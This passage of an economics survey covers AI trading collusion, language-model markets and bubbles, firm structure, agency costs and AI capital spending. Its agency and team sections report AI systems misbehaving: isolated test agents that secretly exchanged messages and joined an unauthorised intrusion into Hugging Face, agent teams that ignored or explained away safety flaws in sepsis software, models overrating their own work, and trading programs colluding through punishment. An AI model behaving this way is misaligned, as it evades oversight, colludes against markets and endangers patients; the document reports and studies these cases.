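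| Standard deviation of noise orders | What sustains the profits | Profit of each program | Price-only investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Punishment | 54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | Discarded trades | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | Discarded trades | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |

### Would smarter rivals compete the profits away?

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the word "collusion" in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. He has a fair point about the law, since antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent and the programs had neither. But Dou and colleagues define collusion by profits and behaviour, and prices lose the same information whether or not that behaviour is called collusion.

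More seriously, these results may not hold with more capable traders. All the informed traders in the experiments were Q-learners, which are very simple compared with current AI. In the three-row example above, a trader whose rival buys 500 shares can raise its profit from $2,500 to $2,813 by buying 750, and it can do so every day if the rival never retaliates. A trader able to work this out would make the trades that Q-learners discard, and prices would become more informative again. Dou and colleagues argue that the bias is a general feature of reinforcement learning, but a few traders without it would be enough to have this effect.

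Collusion sustained by punishment is harder to undo, because a clever newcomer who trades aggressively gets punished too. Better learners might sustain this kind of collusion more easily. When Dou and colleagues gave the programs longer memories, collusion became stronger. This complicates regulation, because limiting the programs' memory might prevent punishment but worsen the learning bias.

In both cases, as the number of programs rose towards nine, they captured a smaller share of the possible cartel profit and prices became more informative. But the incentive to collude also grows with the number of programs. By the model's formulas, a cartel of nine would earn almost three times as much as nine competitors, while a cartel of two would earn 12.5% more than two competitors.

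The programs also had at least 20 million periods to adapt to each other in an unchanging market. Trading firms often train such systems in their own simulators, where they have to guess how rivals will behave. It is not known whether separately trained systems would settle into the same pattern. There is most reason to worry where a few firms trade against each other very often.

### Can language models combine what they know?

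Even traders who compete hard may fail to combine their information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Spyros Galanis had language models trade in a prediction market, where a contract pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 otherwise. Three models took turns trading, and an automatic dealer adjusted the price using a fixed formula. Under that formula, a trader considering only the current round does best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability of yes.

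The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true. Together the traders always knew enough to settle the question, but Galanis varied how much they had to infer from each other's trades:

- Easy: each trader knows one fact, and the contract pays if at least two are yes. All three are.
- Medium: the contract pays only if all three are yes. The third is no, so the last trader knows the answer at once.
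- Hard: the contract again needs three yeses, and all three facts are yes. The first trader should move the price to 0.25, the second to 0.5 and the third to 1.
- Very hard: each trader knows the other two traders' facts but not their own, and the contract pays if exactly two are yes. All three are yes, so it is worth nothing.

In the very hard version, the first trader sees two yeses and cannot tell whether there is a third, so the right price is 0.5. The other traders can infer from that price that the first trader did not see two noes, because the contract would then have been worthless and the price would have gone to 0. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third fact had been no, the second trader could have worked out that the second fact was yes and moved the price to 1. The third trader should therefore infer from the unchanged price that the third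 fact is yes and push the price to 0.

Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In April, Galanis ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the strongest available. The table gives the share of markets in which the final price came within 0.1 of the truth:

| Version | Four most capable teams, January | Newer models, April |
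|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The small decline in the last row could be chance, but the kind of mistake changed more clearly. In the very hard version, the share of markets that ended with a price more than 0.9 away from the truth fell from 30.3% in January to 10.4% in April, while the share with prices close to 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. The newer models more often avoided a bad answer without finding the right one. People have much the same limit, as most manage only about two steps of reasoning about what others know. The April results are already several generations of progress behind, so still newer models may do better.

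Accuracy did not improve when Galanis let the January models post public comments, gave them more rounds or told them to plan ahead. The models' comments suggest that they planned badly. They revealed more private facts in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when some markets ended, even if their own market had rounds left. A trader with this weakness would struggle to design a punishment scheme, although Q-learning can find one without planning.

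More capable models made more money, but each trader's profit fell as the average capability of traders in its market rose, as one would expect from Grossman and Stiglitz's logic.

### Bubbles among machines

Early experiments suggested that language models would make markets calmer. In a 2025 study by Henning and colleagues, cited by Galanis, language models priced an asset close to its true value in a market where people reliably produce bubbles. Larger comparisons from 2026 show that the result depends on which language model is trading.

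Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested fourteen models, mostly in markets of twenty copies of the same one. Each copy started with cash that earned 5% a period and four shares that paid an average dividend of 0.7. A share was therefore worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14 throughout, and the models had all the information they needed to calculate this. The typical pricing errors below are square roots of the average squared errors that Ouyang and Sui report:

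| Model | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |

Switching to a newer version of the same model family could turn a wild market into a nearly perfect one. But across the models, forecasts followed recent prices. After a 10% price rise, the average model's forecast for the return over the next ten periods was about 6 percentage points higher, although the share's value had not changed. Like human investors, the models also tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost. Unlike people, who often fail to act on their forecasts, the models traded on theirs promptly. Instructions discouraging these habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions encouraging them made bubbles larger.

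A market of identical models is an extreme case. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, also mixed different ones. Six models forecast the price of an asset worth 60 over fifty periods, and their forecasts set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 193 if everyone forecasts 200, so a forecasting error that everyone shares turns out to be nearly correct. Human groups in the original experiment produced bubbles in five of six markets. Saxena and colleagues tested fifteen models individually, and five produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Three others, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models, stayed at or very near 60. The rest avoided bubbles but made other systematic errors.

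When Saxena and colleagues put six different models together, bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs. Only two of the models had produced bubbles on their own, but the others joined in. A more capable trader can also profit from a bubble without correcting it. In another test, the researchers placed one Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a bubble-prone model. Gemini began by forecasting 60, but this earned little, so it switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It earned 536 points a period, against 388 for the Qwen models, and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched in the same position, but it earned only 320 and dampened the swings.

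### From the laboratory to real markets

Sceptical traders had little influence in either bubble experiment because they could not bet against a bubble. Ouyang and Sui's traders could not borrow money or sell shares they did not own, and Saxena and colleagues rewarded accurate forecasts. In real markets, a fund that recognises a bubble can sell short, though it may lose a lot of money before the price falls.

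The calm results may instead be too good, because both experiments copy published designs and dividing the dividend by the interest rate is a textbook formula. A model that prices the share at 14 may have recognised an exercise from its training data, and real companies come with no such answer. But a model that has seen an answer may not use it. Galanis's very hard version disguises a famous logic puzzle in which people must work out the colour of their own hats. The models could describe the puzzle when asked about it separately, but none appears to have recognised it while trading.

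Results also vary between studies. In Ouyang and Sui's market, GPT-4o Mini's typical error was about three quarters of the share's value. In Saxena and colleagues' market, it overpriced the asset by about a quarter on average and never produced a bubble, but they ran it, like most of the commercial models, only six times. Even thousands of markets provide less evidence than their number suggests when the same few models trade in all of them, as with Galanis's twelve January teams. These experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would happen.

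AI systems are already trading real money. Dou and colleagues note that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Galanis reports that the trading platform Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Galanis also cites a 2026 study by Sheng and colleagues in which hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what a fund's risks would explain) 2 to 4% a year higher than other funds. This gap could come from better research or from weaker competition among the adopters, so the returns alone are not evidence that AI has made prices more accurate.

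Another study, by Shuaiyu Chen, Lin Peng and Dexin Zhou in 2024, found that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from small investors who trade on price patterns. Dou and colleagues liken these investors to their own price-only investors, who lose money to the programs when noise is low. But those investors would also lose money if the programs were competing, so a better test for collusion is to force one trader to place an unusually large order and see whether its rivals retaliate. Regulators could hardly do this in a live market, but they could run firms' trading systems against each other in a simulator.

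## Would firms keep their present shape, and who would make their decisions?

Share prices depend on what companies earn, and AI could change how companies work as much as how investors trade. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when a baker, a driver and an accountant could sell each other their services. He argued that using a market is costly because someone has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and settle disputes. A manager who can tell an employee what to do avoids much of this. But managing people is costly too, and more so as a firm grows, so a firm expands until doing one more job in-house costs as much as buying it from outside.

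### Cheaper markets or cheaper management?

AI agents could make it cheaper for firms to buy from outside, for example by comparing a thousand suppliers, which would favour smaller firms. They could also make large firms cheaper to run by reading every internal report. We can't tell from Coase's theory which saving would be larger.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect firms to be smaller in fields where knowledge changes quickly. They imagine a customer describing a goal to an AI interface. A thin layer of shared technical standards turns the goal into tasks, and small specialist agents compete to do them. Connecting 20 suppliers' systems directly to one another means maintaining 190 links, while connecting each system to a shared standard takes only 20. For 200 suppliers, the numbers are 19,900 and 200. Specialists can also spread the cost of keeping up with new medical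 guidelines or court rulings over many clients, while a large firm has to keep rewriting its own procedures.

When a job passes through ten suppliers, the buyer has to check each piece and whether the pieces fit together. Klein and Wieczorek's small firms survive only if doubling the number of suppliers on a job less than doubles the cost of checking it. Companies had a similar hope when they split their software into separate services, and were often disappointed. Two programs could use the same name for a data field but define it differently. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company in this line of business, think language models can translate between such systems. They still expect large firms to last in industries with heavy regulation or expensive equipment.

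### When a bigger firm is always better

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives reasons to expect larger firms. Many limits on firm size exist because people pass on knowledge slowly and most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to design them not to shirk. What one copy learns on the job can also improve all the others, so large firms might learn faster than small ones. If skills carry over between industries, the economy could shift quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate everywhere.

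Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model of this at Google DeepMind. It separates competence, which is skill at tasks, from coordination, which is how well workers work together. In their main example, a firm with m workers produces:

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(coordination − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the drag from having more colleagues, which disappears once coordination reaches 1. Output per worker is highest at:

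best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

| Coordination | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (a human specialist in the example) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.97 (a human coordinator) | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Workers' competence does not affect the best size for a firm. Workers who were ten times better at every task would produce ten times as much in firms of the same size. Better coordination makes firms larger, and when the measure of coordination is above 1, a single AI firm ends up supplying almost all of any sufficiently large market.

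In this model, people also stay competitive with AI for longer than tests of individuals would suggest. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Alone, each has a competence of 1.8, because the weaker skill limits the stronger one. A team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5, so it can outperform an AI that is better than any of its members working alone. When Imas and colleagues add an AI that matches the average person, all fourteen people in the example keep their jobs. But the specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, because firms can make as many copies of the AI as they like.

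Job losses can come suddenly. In a version of the model where people have better alternatives to working, all twelve specialists have jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve lose their jobs. Steady employment at a company would therefore give its investors little warning of such a change.

Klein and Wieczorek reach a different conclusion from Imas and colleagues partly because they study a different cost, that of links between firms. The firms in *Organizing Intelligence* never buy from one another, so cheaper contracts cannot make them smaller. Answering Coase's question requires comparing the savings on transactions between firms with the savings on coordination within them, and neither model does this.

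For now, poor coordination among AI agents is an obstacle to the giant AI firm. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks. Models have improved since, but in September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown still credited coordination among agents with less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs.

### Who should own the ovens?

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained firms by what contracts leave out. A contract between a café chain and a local manager can fix the opening hours, but it can't cover every surprise. In the cases it doesn't cover, the café's owner decides. Ownership also affects how hard people work beforehand, because it influences who gets the gains. A manager who spends a year learning the neighbourhood's tastes can profit from that knowledge independently only if she owns the café. If the chain owns it, headquarters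 is in a strong position to claim the gains.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply this theory to a famous argument by Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they would need is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model agrees, as long as the knowledge stays in the manager's head. But AI can turn sales records, transcripts and video into know-how that headquarters can copy. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership of two cafés is better whenever:

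λ > 1 + 3α

λ is the factor by which coordinating the cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could earn alone. If α is 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better when λ is above 1.6. Below that, either arrangement could be better.

Headquarters also has limited attention. If it can keep track of only K out of N cafés, the condition becomes:

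λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés, α at 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow only five cafés, λ has to exceed 2.49 to favour central decisions. If AI allows headquarters to follow all ten, λ only has to exceed 1.24. Both changes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect from AI therefore favour central decisions, and with them larger firms.

They find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to direct when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of US retail sales and employment in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third. But much else changed in those thirty years, and information technology does not always centralise decisions. Klein and Wieczorek cite earlier research by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt in which it decentralised them.

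Central control may also reduce the knowledge it depends on. A manager who expects headquarters to copy every discovery has less reason to make any, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that people may invest less in their skills. Agrawal and colleagues describe a related model by Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet, in which AI that transmits information perfectly reduces the incentive to produce it. This is Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox about share prices, applied to a company.

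If an AI runs the café, though, it doesn't need ownership to motivate it, so the term containing α is no longer needed. Local control could still make sense for other reasons. A local system can react faster, headquarters may have too little data to learn from in rare situations, and the law may require a person on the spot to decide.

The argument for making decisions centrally, taken to its limit, implies that firms would disappear. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, accept that an AI able to plan a whole economy could make firms obsolete. But they add that dividing scarce resources among people who want different things is very hard to compute, even for a highly advanced system.

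### What it costs to trust a manager

Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 theory is about people who run a firm with other people's money. A founder who owns a whole company bears the full cost of a company jet. After selling 60% of the shares, the founder bears only 40 cents of each dollar spent on it. Investors foresee this, so they pay less for the shares or pay for audits. Agency costs include the money spent on such checks and the waste that remains. If AI reduced these costs, outside investors could safely own larger companies.

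Bonuses and share options are the usual remedy, and a standard model gives their best size. Suppose a manager's results equal effort plus luck, and the manager receives a salary plus a share b of the results. Effort costs the manager k × effort² ÷ 2, so the manager chooses effort equal to b ÷ k. A larger share produces more effort but also exposes the manager to more luck, and the owner has to make up for that risk with a higher salary. The risk costs γb²σ² ÷ 2, where σ² is the variance of luck and γ is risk aversion, measured as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. The two sides together gain most when:

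b = 1/(1 + γkσ²)

With γ = 2, k = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the manager should receive half the results, and the contract creates a value of 0.25. If the owner could observe effort directly and pay for it, the value would be 0.5. The difference of 0.25 is the agency cost. Half of it comes from lower effort and half from the risk the manager bears.

| Noise in results (σ²) | Manager's share (b) | Value created | Agency cost |
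|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

AI could move a firm up or down this table. Software that separates a manager's contribution from good luck would reduce the noise. A sudden leap in AI that made profits depend mostly on events outside the company would increase it. Bonuses would then work less well when the manager's decisions mattered most.

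### An agent that works for nothing

This model fails if an AI replaces the manager. It assumes that effort equals b ÷ k, but a bonus has no effect on what the AI does, because the AI has no use for money. The AI's effort is computing time, which the firm buys and can measure. The formula for b, which relies on that assumption about effort, also gives an unworkable contract. If we set γ to zero because the AI doesn't mind risk, then b = 1, which means the AI receives all the results in return for a fixed fee. An owner might sell a business to a human manager this way, but the AI owns nothing and cannot pay the fee.

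The owner still has an agency problem. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing an incomplete contract. Developers cannot specify a reward for every situation, so they cannot be sure what the system has learned to pursue. In an experiment Hadfield and Koh cite, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it also began to suggest hiring an assassin to deal with a troublesome spouse.

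Training can replace the bonus, but it can also push an AI towards the wrong target. The formula leaves this out because luck is the only flaw in the above contract's measure of results. If a developer rewards an AI for the number of customers it serves, harder training may lead it to serve more customers but serve them worse. A human manager's dislike of risk keeps bonuses moderate, but nothing similar limits how hard a developer can train an AI towards a flawed target.

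Monitoring could improve a great deal. A firm can record every step an AI takes and test copies of it in thousands of invented situations, which it cannot do with a human manager. But Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents may find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. A case described by Imas and colleagues suggests that agents that coordinate poorly on assigned work can still coordinate on other things. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in cybersecurity tests found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

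Liability is the hardest of the three to transfer. The threat of damages deters people because they have money to lose. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to adapt it:

- The law could require a registered person or company to answer for each agent. Courts, however, rarely hold people responsible for harm they could not foresee, and an instruction as general as "make $1 million" leaves a lot unforeseen.
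- The law could make the AI a legal person with assets that a court can seize. This would compensate victims, but it would deter the AI only if training had led it to protect its assets.

The first option puts pressure on someone who can retrain the agent or switch it off. It would also favour large firms, because a three-person company cannot pay for a disaster. Klein and Wieczorek also say that liability could reverse the trend towards small firms.

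### Who has the last word?

Firms already reserve experts' scarce time for difficult problems. In a knowledge hierarchy, workers deal with routine problems themselves and pass the rest up to experts. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted by Chatterji and colleagues). *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a model of such firms. AI that can complete projects alone raises output more than AI that can only give advice, but the most knowledgeable people gain most from it, while less knowledgeable workers benefit more from the advice-only kind. In the model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), firms employ fewer but more knowledgeable workers, and each manager supervises more people.

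Aaron Chatterji, who was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter came out, and his colleagues do not predict whether start-ups or established firms would gain more. Start-ups have no old procedures to rebuild, but established firms have their own data, computing power and ties to AI developers. A founder could use AI agents to build a large business alone, but so could anyone else with the same agents, and competition might leave little profit for any of them.

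Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which the final decision should go to whoever has the highest ratio, defined as the chance of correcting a mistake divided by the chance of spoiling a correct decision. Suppose an AI corrects 60% of mistakes and spoils 5% of correct decisions, while a manager corrects 30% and spoils 2%. The ratios are 12 and 15, so the manager should decide last, despite correcting half as many mistakes. If the AI spoiled only 3% of correct decisions, its ratio would be 20 and it should decide last instead.

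The research group Epoch AI has tested how close AI is to this point by giving models its own staff's work. The first round, in October, had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% in November and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

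An employer can't save 82% of a salary, because someone who knows the job has to find and fix the rest. The models also rated their own work above better work by people. A reviewer with that bias makes good decisions worse, so under Zhong's rule people should make the final decisions on such tasks for now. Epoch's work is only one kind of office work, and a 17-point gain by the best model in under a month suggests that this advice could soon be out of date.

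### Nine agents and a missing supervisor

Replacing a department takes more than one capable agent, and a team of agents can behave worse than its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

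Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team made up of a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model:

| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team against single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points |

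Each programmer kept to its own part of the software. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the whole system was safe, and when they noticed a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. Economists see a similar problem in human teams, where people may slack because they share the credit, and usually recommend better incentives. A bonus would have changed nothing here because none of these agents was lazy or greedy.

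Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems. This is a problem for Klein and Wieczorek's small specialists, which depend on cheap and reliable checking. The best remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with a safety lead, one programmer with the authority to change any part of the software. In Grossman and Hart's theory, that authority comes with ownership, but an AI given such authority can evidently use it well without owning anything.

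The original team was rather poorly organised, since its members could not message each other, and a human company set up the same way might also have failed. All five models came from one developer, and newer ones have appeared since. But an owner could not have predicted the result by testing a single agent. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest on another task.

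## How should a firm invest when productivity might suddenly jump?

Companies can't use thousands of AI agents until a firm builds the data centres to run them, and that firm has to invest before it knows how much the agents' work will be worth. It cannot get its money back if it builds too much, and it may lose customers if it builds too little.

### The value of waiting

The textbook rule is to invest when net present value is positive. Net present value is what a project's expected future profits are worth today, minus its cost. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and takes a year to build. When it opens, it will be worth $160 million if AI has made a leap and $80 million if it hasn't, with even odds. The average is $120 million, which is worth $109.1 million today at a discount rate of 10%. The net present value is therefore $9.1 million, so the firm should build.

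But the firm could wait a year and build only if the leap happens. It would then pay $100 million for something worth $145.5 million, because the data centre would still take a year to open. The leap has a 50% chance of happening, so the expected gain is half of $45.5 million, which is worth $20.7 million today after discounting by a year. That is more than twice the value of building now. Economists call this the option to wait, and it is worth most when spending is irreversible and the uncertainty will soon be resolved.

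Competition makes waiting less attractive. The firm should wait only if the chance that a rival takes the whole market during that year is below 56%. Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, evidently thinks the risk is high. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that he told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, "but that's not the world that we live in".

Firms can also give up the option to wait by making purchase commitments long before they build. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $332 billion of these commitments at the end of March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, and $924 billion by the end of September, according to Fitzgerald.

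### Equipment that soon goes out of date

Next year's chips will be better, which is another reason to wait. If the same computing power costs 20% less in a year, waiting is worth $29.8 million in the example, and the firm should wait unless its chance of losing the market is above 69%.

Equipment that ages quickly also has to earn more while it lasts, because each year it must cover both the return investors require and its loss of value. Wachter and Wachter put the required return at 15% for AI equipment and 5% for other business assets, and the yearly loss of value at 25% and 7%. So $100 of AI equipment has to bring in $40 a year, compared with $12 for $100 of other assets.

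The 25% corresponds to a useful life of four years, but companies generally assume longer lives in their accounts. Alphabet generally assumes six years for servers and networking equipment, which made up about 65% of its infrastructure spending last quarter, and between seven and 40 years for data centres. Amazon raised its assumed life for servers from three years to six by 2024, then cut it to five for some servers in 2025 because AI was advancing so fast. Assuming a longer life raises reported profit, even though the chips last no longer. Wachter and Wachter estimate that such changes reduced annual depreciation costs across Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon by more than $10 billion.

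Software can make equipment obsolete too. Meta expects its Muse model to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. The same chips could then handle ten times as many requests, and Meta would have too many chips unless demand grew about as fast.

### The spending so far

Wachter and Wachter collected the capital expenditure of the five companies that do most of the building. It was about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Their forecast for 2026, made in June, was $755 billion, or 2.4% of US GDP. Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP.

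Companies have since raised their plans. The last column is from Fitzgerald's October tally and covers all of them except Oracle.

| $ billion | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | – |
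| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | about 795, with Oracle at 65 |

In the third quarter, the four largest spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's finance chief blamed its small cut on late deliveries from outside suppliers of capacity and said demand still exceeded supply, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

Some of the increase in spending only covers higher prices. In April, Microsoft planned to spend about $190 billion and attributed $25 billion of that to higher component prices, according to Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*.

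### How much equipment a possible boom justifies

Wachter and Wachter model a productivity boom, a rare, sudden and lasting jump in what capital and labour can produce. The AI sector's output is z^(1−α) × K^α, where K is its equipment, z is its productivity and α is capital's share of income. Each additional machine adds less than the one before. Firms therefore buy machines until the last one is expected to add just enough output to cover r + δ, the required return plus depreciation. They have to order before they know whether a boom is coming, so the amount they want is:

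K* = z × (αΩ ÷ (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

Ω = (1 − p) + p × e^((1−α)ξ)

Here p is the chance of a boom next year, and e^ξ is the factor by which a boom multiplies productivity. Ω is 1 if no boom is possible and rises with both the chance and the size of a boom.

Suppose α is 1/3 and there is a 50% chance of a boom that multiplies productivity by 2.7. Then e^((1−α)ξ) is 2.7^(2/3), or 1.94, and Ω is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.94 = 1.47. Raising this to the power of 1.5 gives 1.78, so firms want 78% more equipment than if no boom were possible.

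| Chance of a boom next year | Ω | Extra equipment wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4% | 1.04 | 6% |
| 25% | 1.23 | 37% |
| 50% | 1.47 | 78% |
| 100% | 1.94 | 170% |

If a boom has even odds of arriving, a firm that follows the formula will turn out to have invested too much half the time. Without the boom, the last $100 of equipment brings in $27 instead of the required $40, which is a return of 2% after $25 of depreciation. With the boom, the return is 28%, so the average is the required 15%.

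The formula leaves out the option to wait because it assumes that firms can sell unneeded equipment for what it is worth new. With Wachter and Wachter's numbers, if two years of even odds passed without a boom, the five companies would want to sell about $460 billion of equipment at once, and nobody would pay full price for it. Firms that foresaw this would build less. But if the companies stopped buying equipment, depreciation would remove the surplus in about two years. This quick obsolescence limits the cost of overbuilding, although the buildings would stay empty for longer.

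### Working backwards to a factor of 2.7

Having derived how much firms should spend for a given boom, Wachter and Wachter reverse the calculation and ask what size of boom would justify the actual spending. They assume that firms were only replacing old equipment in 2022. Spending of $155 billion and depreciation of 25% then imply a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the five companies will have spent about $2,452 billion, if the estimate for 2027 is right. The model divides this into three parts:

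- $155 billion to replace the first year's depreciation
- $1,047 billion to raise the stock to its new level of $1,667 billion
- $1,250 billion to replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years

The stock of equipment grows by a factor of 2.7. In the model, equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so productivity must have risen by the same factor. Because the required return cancels out of the calculation, the estimate depends less on guesses about what investors demand.

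Other assumptions matter more. Wachter and Wachter calculated the first and fourth rows below, and the others apply their formulas to different inputs.

| Assumption | Productivity jump that justifies the spending |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.7 |
| October guidance for 2026 | 2.7 |
| As above, with 13% of spending in 2026 and 2027 due to higher prices, as at Microsoft | 2.5 |
| AI equipment and buildings lose 15% of their value a year on average | 2.2 |
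| Firms already expect even odds of another such jump each year | 1.9 |
| No jump so far, but even odds of one next year | 4.9 |

Wachter and Wachter keep the size of the boom at 2.7 even with slower depreciation, because they regard the boom as a real event whose size shouldn't depend on how long chips last. But spending is their only evidence for that size, and with 15% depreciation the size consistent with spending is 2.2.

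The last two rows are a bigger difficulty. Wachter and Wachter assume that the jump happened before 2024 and that firms foresaw no others while planning through 2027. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that some anticipation would make the estimate "somewhat lower". With even odds, the estimate falls to 1.9. In the last row, the spending is a bet on a jump that hasn't happened. We therefore can't tell from total spending whether a company is catching up with a boom or betting on the next one.

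### Growth to 2030 and beyond

Wachter and Wachter then add two more possible booms of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter explains that a coin flip best represents the fact that nobody knows whether a boom will come. The odds in the table therefore reflect that ignorance and are not estimated from the spending.

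| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra GDP | Later AI investment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

For the singularity scenario, the paper's abstract gives 58 percentage points of extra growth by 2030, but its introduction gives about 40. The table supports 58. Three booms, including the first, multiply AI output by about 19.8. Since AI starts at 3.1% of the economy, this adds 3.1% × 18.8, or about 58%.

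However, the introduction's figure may be better for 2030, because the 58% applies only once firms have bought all the equipment they want. Elsewhere, Wachter and Wachter assume that firms close only a third of the gap each year from 2029. Applying that rule to their numbers gives extra output of about 40% in 2030, rising towards 58% over the following years.

All this growth comes from the AI sector, because the model holds the rest of the economy's output fixed. Cheaper AI could also help a hospital or a builder produce more, and Wachter agrees that leaving this out makes the estimates too low. Even the moderate scenario adds about as much annual growth as the 1990s information technology boom did.

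Wachter and Wachter set the chance of a boom after 2030 at 4% a year, which they infer from share prices. Dividends on the S&P 500 are about 1% of the index's value. If investors require an 8% return, dividends must grow by 7% a year, and a 4% annual chance of a 2.7-fold jump produces expected growth of about 7%. This calculation attributes to the AI sector a growth rate taken from the whole stock market. It also ignores share buybacks, which return a lot of cash to investors, and counting them would lower the implied growth. With the 4% chance, AI's expected contribution to GDP by 2050 is 30% in the moderate scenario and 231% in the singularity scenario.

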